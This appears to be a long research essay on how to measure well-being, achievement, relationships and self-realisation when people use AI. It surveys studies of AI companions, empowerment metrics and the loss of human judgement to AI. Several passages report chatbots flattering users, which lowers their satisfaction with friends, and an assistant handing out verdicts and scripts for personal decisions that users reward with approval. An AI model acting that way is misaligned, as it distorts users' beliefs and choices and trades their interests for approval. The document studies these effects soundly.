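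Leo's recollection won't help much. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later they asked them where each idea and sentence had come from. When the idea had come from AI and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

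### Whether the work feels like one's own

A measurer who can't calculate a person's own share of an achievement might ask whether the person feels ownership or pride. Several recent studies have found that AI reduces such feelings. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 participants and found that using AI made people feel less ownership of the work and find it less meaningful.

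Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 250 British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On seven-point scales, they rated the effort in their solo work at 5.39 and in their AI-assisted work at 3.86. Positive emotions, a ten-item measure that includes pride, scored 5.47 for the solo work and 4.56 for the AI-assisted work. The participants chose which works to recall, so some of the gap may reflect the kinds of work people hand to AI.

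A randomized experiment gives cleaner evidence of a much smaller effect. In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, researchers showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same three slogans for a health campaign. They told half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and half that AI software had. The AI label lowered people's ratings of how meaningful the task was by 0.07 standard deviations. It also cut the proportion who volunteered their own slogan by 3.4 percentage points. About 26% of all participants volunteered one. No participants had used AI for the task, so believing that AI had done the earlier work was enough to change how they felt about contributing.

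People can also feel that a task is their own when they did little of the difficult work. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 42% were sure they could have done the first task without AI, compared with 63% for the second. Some had written children's books or graphic novels and used AI for illustrations they couldn't draw. The percentages are rough because the study had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users. But respondents' explanations suggest that felt ownership depends on who made the decisions, which is closer to Kim and colleagues' measure of direction than to their measure of execution.

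A product's design can also shift these feelings. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. This may be because longer prompts contain more of the person's own thinking, or just because they take longer to type.

Willingness to take credit for a text is different from feeling ownership of it. *Who Thinks First?* measured ownership by asking people whether they would be comfortable publishing an essay under their own name. But people can feel little ownership of AI-generated text and still declare themselves its author, according to *Owning what one did not make*.

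Testing people without the AI doesn't rely on their feelings or require dividing credit between them and the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with a chatbot for the first 12. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning for three more problems, and the people who had used it did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout. A test like this measures the competence someone is left with after a task, but it can't determine how much of Leo's finished book is his.

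### When machines do the difficult part

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation could open "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve things through their work that they once could. As Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, they judge an achievement by the value of its output, the person's causal contribution, the effort or sacrifice it required and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation can reduce all of these except voluntariness. How much it reduces them depends on whether people supervise the machine, maintain it or follow its instructions, as warehouse workers do when an algorithm plans their route.

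Other philosophers have extended the worry. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther argue that full automation would also remove the point of striving for certain results at work. Brett Karlan expects the losses to fall especially on already disadvantaged people.

Scripter accepts that some gaps will appear but doubts that Danaher and Nyholm have shown an overall loss. One reason is what he calls achievement spread, in which automating one task lets less skilled people succeed more often at a larger aim. Suppose a rural doctor cures 100 patients a year and her part in treating each one has a difficulty of 8, for a total achievement of 800. A diagnostic AI reduces the difficulty of her part to 6 but helps her cure 150 patients, so her total rises to 900. If the difficulty had fallen to 5, her total would have dropped to 750.

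Scripter also considers a technology that lets anyone heal the sick with a touch. The difficulty of healing is then close to 0, and so is the total achievement, however many patients recover. He replies that AI won't make medicine that easy in the near or middle term, because surgery, patient education and other parts of the job will still be hard. His case against an overall loss therefore depends on a forecast about technology, and he says that philosophy can't settle how common achievement spread will be.

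People may also use the time they save to do something else that is difficult, which Scripter calls an achievement swap. An economist told him that statistics software had taken over laborious calculations and freed researchers to do the conceptual work of modelling, which was also difficult but more enjoyable. A measure that tracked only the old task would count the achievement lost there but not the achievement gained from the new one.

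Scripter doubts that choosing a route between the shelves was ever much of an achievement for warehouse workers, and thinks they have lost autonomy instead. If he is right, their achievement scores would barely change, and anyone trying to measure the harm would have to look at something other than achievement.

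## Measuring relationships

A person can score high on one measure of relationships and low on another. A receptionist may talk to sixty people a day and have nobody to drive her home from hospital, while a sailor may be very close to a husband she sees for three months a year. According to the US National Academies, social well-being has no generally accepted definition that would determine which of these facts to record.

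Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, offer a division that helps. Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. They split relational well-being into engagement and quality. Engagement covers whether relationships exist and how much time people spend in them. Quality has three components:

- Support is the good a relationship does as a means to something else, such as help during an illness.
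- Connection is the good of the relationship as an end in itself, such as intimacy.
- Emergent goodness is whatever is good about a relationship beyond what it does for any particular person. Two friends who run a choir, for instance, may keep a whole village on speaking terms.

Most of what researchers can measure fits somewhere in this division:

| What to measure | Where it fits | What it leaves out |
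|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | Engagement | Whether any of them matters to the person |
| Time spent together | Engagement | Whether they spent the time laughing or arguing |
| Support available | Support | Whether the person enjoys the helpers' company |
| Felt closeness | Connection | What the other person feels |
| Loneliness | Mostly connection | How many friends the person has |
| Reciprocity | No place of its own | Whether either side welcomes the exchange |
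| Whether the relationship is good for both sides | Support and connection, measured for each person | Effects on everyone else |

Reciprocity needs its own measure, because someone who receives plenty of help and never gives any could score well on all the usual questions about support. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies*, which starts from Chinese culture, makes reciprocal obligation one of its four dimensions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Social Relationships and Loneliness Measures* lists a scale for giving support and one for perceiving it. Researchers have to ask both people in a relationship to find out whether it is good for both. If a man rates his marriage 9 and his wife rates it 4, the average of 6.5 doesn't reflect how either of them sees the marriage.

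*The Impact of Changing Social Support on Older Persons' Onset of Loneliness* distinguishes between emotional support, practical help, information and feedback on decisions. A chatbot can give information and feedback, and its replies can feel like sympathy. So survey respondents may count a chatbot when answering "Does anyone listen to you?" but probably won't when answering "Who would look after you if you were ill?"

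### What a loneliness scale asks

Most studies of AI companions use loneliness as their main measure of social life. The three-item UCLA scale, one of the most widely used loneliness scales, asks people how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. In *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often". Totals run from 3 to 9, and the study counted people who scored 5 or more as lonely.

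None of the three items asks how many friends a person has. In the theory behind the scale, which *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* quotes, loneliness is the unpleasant experience of having a network of relationships that is "deficient in some important way". People judge a deficiency against what they want, so in simplified form:

loneliness = connection wanted − connection had

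Suppose Walter wants a level of connection of 8 and has 6, a gap of 2. Two close friends die, and his connection falls to 3. Over the next few years he comes to want only 5, so the gap is 2 again. His loneliness score may return to where it began, just as life satisfaction can recover when people lower their standards.

The score can also stay the same because the scale has a minimum of 3. A woman who hardly ever feels lonely scores 3 whether she has eight friends or four. Something other than a friend, such as a dog, a radio or a chatbot, may also keep her from feeling lonelier.

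For *Mental health and social isolation under repeated mild lockdowns in Japan*, Yamamoto, Uchiumi and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people in May 2020 and February 2021. Among 4,201 men, the average loneliness score barely changed, from 23.94 to 24.03, while the average social network score fell from 9.50 to 9.17. That drop was about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which may have been too small for most of them to feel. Women's average social network score fell more, from 10.86 to 10.31, and their loneliness rose.

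Loneliness scales pick up some losses. In *Loneliness during COVID-19*, people with fewer friends to call in an emergency scored higher on a measure of social loneliness. But *Risk factors for loneliness*, a literature review, found that although people with larger networks are usually less lonely, studies following older adults over time often find no significant effect of network size. How often people socialise seems to matter more. Loneliness is also slow to change. *Trajectories of loneliness in later life* followed older people in England for ten years, and only just over a quarter of them belonged to groups whose loneliness rose or fell, though many of the others must have lost friends in that time.

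Measures of network and support can also give different results. In *Starting an undergraduate degree amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 58 students, loneliness correlated at −.35 with network size and only −.19 with the average support the network gave. With a sample that small, any correlation weaker than about .26 would have failed the usual test of significance, so the result can't establish that support was unrelated to loneliness.

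### Relief from loneliness

AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. They are a good test of whether loneliness scores can stand in for a measure of relationships, because they could lower a person's score without adding anyone to that person's life.

AI companions do lower loneliness, at least for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of a randomly assigned activity. Among the 54 who talked to a chatbot, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. Among the 46 who talked to another person, it fell from 38.4 to 31.3, or 0.24 standard deviations. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension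 checks, mostly on one confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

The human partner in this experiment was a stranger from the same recruitment site, and so a weak substitute for a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that human peers may offer benefits a chatbot doesn't, such as access to a wider social network. Fifteen minutes is too short to measure such benefits.

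De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version, in which 314 people completed daily 15-minute chats and 362 people in a control group only rated their loneliness. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. Scores after chatting were significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the experiment most clearly shows relief after each session.

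The relief seems to come mainly from feeling heard. In a further experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an impersonal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to tasks such as arithmetic had no significant effect. People rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12, respectively.

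### Less time with people

People can become less lonely while socialising less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They measured loneliness from 1 to 4 with an eight-item UCLA scale, and socialising with people from 0 to 5. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, with a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each. Measuring only loneliness would have suggested an improvement and missed the fall in socialising. The study cannot show that the chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one, and the season or the holidays could explain both.

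Participants who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10), which includes distress at being separated from it. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to types of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. These results are therefore correlations, and people who felt lonelier during the study may have chatted more as a result.

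*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Its well-being score averaged six items, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (about 0.15). The product of the two coefficients, roughly −0.02, is the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that runs through in-person contact. By that route, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being.

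The association is small and could run the other way. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. A man who started using a chatbot after his friends moved away would fit their results as well as a man who dropped his friends for the chatbot. 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site, and those who did return had lower well-being to begin with. The researchers corrected for differences they had measured but could not correct for others.

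### Higher expectations of friends

Randomised evidence exists on the narrower question of what happens when a chatbot constantly agrees with people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral chatbot, a challenging chatbot or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

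People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Both groups spent almost the same amount of time with others. The sycophantic group felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers randomised the chatbots and not the gap, so the evidence that the gap explains the drop is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot caused it.

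Walter's loneliness score stayed flat because he came to expect less. Here, participants seem to have come to expect more of their friends after having an endlessly agreeable listener. Their friends were presumably no worse than before, and participants didn't report feeling significantly less understood by them. So a change in expectations can lower people's satisfaction with relationships that haven't changed, or keep a loneliness score flat despite a real change.

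Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot may change what people expect from talking to someone close to them. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

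These comparisons are between kinds of chatbot, so they don't show whether using a neutral one is better or worse for someone's social life than using none. The three-week trial also steered people towards questionable plans, such as ending a friendship, where flattery was likely to matter most. But the result should still worry any developer who trains on users' preferences, because when 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

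### Whether a bond with a machine should count

The case for counting a bond with an AI companion starts with people who have few alternatives. A housebound man may say that talking to his AI companion is the best part of his day. If the relationships score leaves out this bond, he scores the same as a man in the same position who has nobody and nothing to talk to. A hedonist would count the bond because the pleasure and relief are real, and a value theorist might count it if the man values it on reflection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

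One objection is that bonds with machines damage bonds with people. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, argue that relational chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while but leave people with less time and motivation to meet others and with unrealistic expectations of friends and partners. They want developers to discontinue most or all such products. VanderWeele's *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?* concludes that people whose capacity for real relationships weakens are flourishing less. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial supports the point about expectations, at least for sycophantic chatbots, but it found no loss of time with others. The objection is about the effects of chatbots, and if a chatbot erodes someone's friendships, a good measure of friendships will record the damage whether or not the bond with the chatbot counts toward the score.

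Another objection is that the bond, whatever its effects, isn't the right kind of relationship. Ruan and colleagues say that people in healthy relationships confide in each other, build up a shared history and make sacrifices for each other, and that relationships with chatbots lack these things. The point about history is weakening, since in 2024 De Freitas and colleagues had already given their chatbot a memory of earlier conversations. The point about sacrifice holds up better, because a chatbot that listens all night gives up nothing, unlike a friend who spends a Saturday helping you move house. In *Happiness in the AI age*, Verhoef and Ugar (2026) reach a similar conclusion using the work of the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who held that happiness includes friendship with people close to us and just relations with distant others. They argue that an AI system or robot can't be the "other"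 in either, though they leave open whether it could be a "virtual other".

If chatbots have no interests or experiences of their own, the reciprocity objection is convincing for fulfilment, because fulfilment includes what a person shares with others. It also explains why measuring feelings isn't enough. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, 32 people wrongly believed that their chatbot was a person. Their loneliness fell by 0.30 standard deviations, at least as much as it did for people with a real human partner, so a loneliness score doesn't show whether the companion exists.

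Developers can collect data before settling whether contact with a chatbot counts, provided they record human and machine contact separately. If someone goes from three hours a day with people to one hour with people and two with a chatbot, a combined total stays at three hours. Anyone who thinks the chatbot counts can add the separate figures together later, but nobody can recover them from the total. The housebound man's relief still shows up in his loneliness score and in any measure of his mood.

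### The smallest set of indicators that reveals substitution

Five indicators seem to be the minimum for noticing that machine contact has replaced human contact. Suppose Amara takes the job abroad and talks to a companion app every evening. Her answers, which are invented, might look like this:

| Indicator | What to ask | Before the move | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | The three UCLA items, scored 3 to 9 | 4 | 4 |
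| Time | Hours a day with people, in person or on calls; separately, hours with chatbots | 3 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Support | How many people would look after her if she were ill | 6 | 1 |
| Connection | How well people understand her, from 1 to 7; separately, how well chatbots do | 6 and no answer | 4 and 6 |
| Giving | How many people turned to her for help in the past month | 5 | 1 |

Nothing seems to have happened if we look only at the loneliness row. That row is still worth keeping, because a rise would show that the app had failed even as a comfort. The time row records the swap, but a busy month at work could also cut her hours with people. The support row helps to show whether she has lost the relationships or only postponed them. Zhang and colleagues' question about time covered only face-to-face contact, so it would miss Amara's calls to her sister.

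The connection row scores people and chatbots separately, and Ibrahim and colleagues' trial shows why. With a single question about feeling understood, the app's score of 6 could hide the fall from 6 to 4 in the score for people. The giving row picks up a loss that Amara may not feel. Zhang and colleagues point out that when people turn their attention from friends to chatbots, the friends also lose company and support. An evaluator who has room for a sixth indicator should ask one of those friends how the relationship is going.

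Amara's answers would show that substitution had happened, but not that the app had caused it. She lost most of her contact by moving, and the app may have made six hard months easier. To separate the app's effect from the move's, an evaluator would have to compare newcomers randomly assigned to use the app with others assigned to go without it. Ruan and colleagues call this comparison essential. Both groups would answer all five questions.

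## Measuring self-realisation

Amara's self-realisation score is 7 out of 10 in both of her possible lives, but the two 7s could mean different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the distinction that Gewirth, an American philosopher, drew in a 1998 book between aspiration-fulfilment, which is satisfying one's deepest desires, and capacity-fulfilment, which is making the best of oneself. Suppose Amara's deepest desire is to lead the choir she founded at home, but the job abroad would use abilities that her present job leaves idle. She might score 9 for aspirations and 5 for capacities if she stays, and the reverse if she goes. Both lives average 7, but staying scores four points higher than going if only aspirations are measured, and four points lower if only capacities are.

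Gewirth thought aspirations needed correcting because they can be mistaken or immoral. Someone might long to be a famous novelist without realising how much work it takes or how little happiness it may bring, or might want to dominate other people. Capacity-fulfilment deals with both problems because it is about what a person should want. Like perfectionism, it requires a judgement about which capacities are best. Gewirth added a moral limit, so that nobody could make the best of themselves as an SS officer, however well they did the job.

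Gewirth gives some guidance on judging capacities. He looked at a few major commitments rather than the number of goals a person reaches, and noted that every occupation, from electrician to philosopher, has its own standards of excellence. He also thought that what it means to make the best of oneself changes with age, so a retired electrician shouldn't score lower because she no longer wires houses.

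### Questionnaires about growth

People who fill in Ryff's personal growth scale report whether they are learning and changing. The scale doesn't measure whether they are changing for the better, so someone who has spent ten years becoming more skilled at fraud could agree with most of the statements.

The psychologist Alan Waterman and his colleagues published a 21-item questionnaire on eudaimonic well-being in 2010. It asks people whether they have discovered who they are, whether they are developing their best potential and whether their activities express who they are. These questions mix Gewirth's two senses. A surgeon who is brilliant at a job that never felt like hers and a devoted painter with no talent might each agree with half of the questions, and would then receive the same total score.

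In 2018 the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman published a 30-item scale based on Abraham Maslow's descriptions of self-actualising people. It covers ten characteristics, including purpose, authenticity, equanimity, creativity and peak experiences. A high score means someone resembles the people Maslow admired. An anxious, quarrelsome composer would lose points for equanimity even if she were making superb use of her gifts.

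Gewirth observed that many people never aim at self-fulfilment but reach it as a by-product of other pursuits, such as composing music or working for a political cause. These people may have given little thought to their potential, so their answers to questions about it could be less reliable than those of someone who reads a lot of self-help books. Others, such as a woman who left school at twelve, may not know what they could have become.

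### The distance from an ideal

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins offered a way to let people supply their own standard. In his self-discrepancy theory of 1987, the actual self is the person someone believes they are, the ideal self is the person they would like to be, and the ought self is the person they feel obliged to be. Respondents list up to ten attributes for each. In its simplest form, the score counts opposites and synonyms across two of the lists:

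discrepancy = mismatches − matches

Suppose a man calls himself patient, funny, timid and disorganised, and would ideally be patient, funny, bold and organised. His discrepancy is the number of mismatches minus the number of matches, which is 2 − 2 = 0. If he becomes bold, it falls to 1 − 3 = −2. Higgins linked gaps between the actual and ideal selves to disappointment and sadness, and gaps between the actual and ought selves to guilt and anxiety.

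The gap between a person and their ideal is close to a measure of aspiration-fulfilment, and no outsider has to decide what is best in the person. But a cruel ideal counts as much as a kind one, and people can close the gap by lowering their ideals. Learning can also widen it. After a month of lessons, a cellist may believe he is halfway to being the player he wants to be. Five years later he plays far better, but he has also learned what good playing involves, and his ideal may have risen by more than his playing has improved. His personal growth score would then rise while the gap widened.

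### Counting the futures that are open

The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging people's lives partly by their capabilities, the things they are really able to do and be. He compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving: both go hungry, but the person fasting could eat. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of doings and beings within their reach, so the two have different capability sets even if they eat the same amount. Sen rejected measuring a set by counting its options, because three awful options would count as much as three excellent ones.

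Researchers in artificial intelligence arrived at a formula for open possibilities by another route. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, puts a number on this preparedness. It is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about their future states:

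empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*A* is what the person does and *S* is the state they later observe. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about that state, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so the result describes what the person could bring about, regardless of what they actually do.

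If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct futures a person can reach. Someone with eight reachable futures has log₂(8) = 3 bits, and someone with four has log₂(4) = 2 bits. Halving the number of futures always removes one bit. Going from sixteen careers to eight therefore reduces empowerment as much as going from two to one, although only the second change leaves a person with no choice.

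The number of different outcomes matters, however many actions lead to them. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect, so the agent has two distinct choices, or 1 bit. A job-seeker with 100 advertisements, 99 of them for the same warehouse, is in much the same position.

A little evidence suggests that people care about empowerment in this sense. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher. A control task is very different from choosing a career, though.

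Developers of AI assistants are drawn to empowerment because they can try to increase it without working out what a user wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed adding human empowerment to an assistant's reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), an assistant learns to write only text that a language model can easily predict, such as boilerplate code. The human then makes the design decisions, which are harder to predict. This division of labour seems sensible for self-realisation too, unless the predictable parts are the ones a beginner needs to practise.

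But because the formula leaves out goals, a choice among eight trivial futures scores as high as a choice among eight careers. A woman who can paint her front door any of eight colours has 3 bits of empowerment, even if she can't change anything else.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising empowerment leaves a person worse off. The person has one of four goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal reachable. The person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 =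 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant trying to maximise empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches.

The remedy is to bring goals back in. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI objective built on people's power to attain goals. In the form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the measurer lists goals a person might have and estimates the chance, *C*, that she would reach each one if she pursued it:

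power = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

An exponent ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, one certain career contributes 1 to the sum, while two careers with a 50% chance each contribute only 0.5 between them. The invented cases below use ζ = 2 and a list of eight careers:

| What the person can reach | Empowerment | Sum of *C*² | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight careers, with certainty | 3 bits | 8 | 3 |
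| Four of the eight, with certainty | 2 bits | 4 | 2 |
| All eight, with a 50% chance of each and unemployment otherwise | 1.5 bits | 2 | 1 |
| None of the eight, but eight colours of front door | 3 bits | 0 | No finite score |

Adding goals solves the front-door problem but makes the score depend on who writes the list. If nobody thinks to include beekeeping, losing the chance to keep bees doesn't lower the score. The estimates of *C* also require a model of how this person would pursue goals she may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't claim that either measure is a safe objective on its own.

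They also examine whether self-realisation could be measured by how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens to them. A fulfilled life presumably expresses what someone cares about, but outcomes can also reveal a goal that the person failed to reach. If everyone in a town who tries to become a nurse ends up as a cook, and vice versa, their jobs reveal exactly what they wanted, though none of them has it. In a two-goal example from the paper, the measure is 0.9 bits both for a system that delivers the right outcome 90% of the time and for one that delivers the wrong outcome 90% of the time.

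Even a perfect measure of open futures would leave out what people do with them. A student who could still enter any of eight professions has 3 bits. Twenty years later she is an excellent surgeon, and perhaps only two of those professions remain open to her, so she has 1 bit. Her score fell because she realised one of her possibilities. The measure therefore seems more useful for judging whether a school or an assistant gives young people a fair start than how far a sixty-year-old has realised herself.

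### Whose values the "true self" reflects

A measurer might instead ask an observer, or an AI model, to judge whether someone is becoming who they really are. Psychologists have found that such judgements depend heavily on the observer's own values.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe published three experiments on this in 2014. In the first, people read about changes in someone's behaviour and judged how far each change reflected that person's true self. They thought a change reflected it more when they considered the change morally good. By that pattern, they would say that a neglectful father who becomes devoted has revealed his true self, and that a devoted father who becomes neglectful has lost touch with his. In the second, the participants' politics affected their judgements. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, describing the original work, says this is because political views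 guide what people regard as morally positive.

The third experiment tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with considered beliefs. One case described a man who was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see his true self in the attraction. People still tended to see the true self in the side they considered good, whether it was a feeling or a belief.

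These experiments mean that two observers with the same facts can give different scores for self-realisation because they disagree about morality or politics, though they don't settle whether people have true selves. An AI model that learns from human ratings will probably pick up the same tendency. A single model could also do more harm than a mixed group of human raters, because it would apply one leaning to everybody, while the raters' leanings may partly cancel out.

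An evaluator can look for this bias by reversing the story. Suppose a rater gives 8 to a woman who leaves a law firm to raise her children and 4 to a woman who leaves full-time parenting to join a law firm. If the two accounts match in everything else, including how much each woman wanted the change and how well it suits her abilities, the four-point gap comes from the rater. Giving the same pairs to raters with opposing politics would show whether the gap reverses.

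Gewirth might object that some moral judgement belongs in the score, since he wouldn't credit the swindler or the SS officer with making the best of himself. Designers who agree with him can write down the moral rule and apply it as a separate step. Others can then see and dispute the rule, which they can't do if raters apply it without stating it when they judge who someone really is.

### Handing one's judgement to an AI

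Anyone who wants to know whether an AI assistant is drawing people away from their own values faces the same difficulty. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

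Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's picture of reality, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to it. This largely avoids having to identify the user's true self. For example, a rater has to recognise that someone asked an AI whether to leave her husband and accepted its answer, but doesn't have to decide whether she really wanted to leave him.

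The conversations were from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Another step grouped similar cases and summarised them, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading users' conversations.

Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe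 potential for reality distortion.

The severe rates are less certain than they look. In validation, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but by that standard, confusing moderate with severe still counted as agreement. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted action, of which only about 250 were severe. If the model wrongly rated one in fifty moderate cases as severe, those errors would account for all the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

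In the summaries of these conversations, some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. In most cases, users asked for verdicts and scripts, and the AI supplied them without pushing anyone.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect harm only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who gradually adopts an AI's values may never notice the change.

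A developer who treated thumbs-up ratings as evidence of self-realisation would sometimes reward replies that undermine it. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't really theirs, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

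Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict the replies people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had the model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. So the model didn't reduce the problem, but it also didn't make it much worse, as raw user ratings might have.

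In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study's definition is closer to aspiration-fulfilment than to capacity-fulfilment. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. On this view, losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't harm someone who has GPS. But a gifted writer who lets an assistant draft all her letters could approve of every word and still lose one of her best capacities. To detect that loss, an evaluator would have to ask her to write without the assistant, much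 as researchers took the chatbot away from people working on fractions.

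## Measuring by a person's own aims and values

A standard questionnaire can miss what matters most to a particular person. Neither Ryff's scales nor the PERMA-Profiler, for instance, includes a question about how Amara's choir is going. Standard questions can also cover areas that a person cares little about, as *Domains of quality of life freely expressed by cancer patients* points out. Individualised measures let each person choose what is measured. They suit any account in which the person sets the standard, such as value fulfilment theory.

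### Five areas of life, rated and weighted

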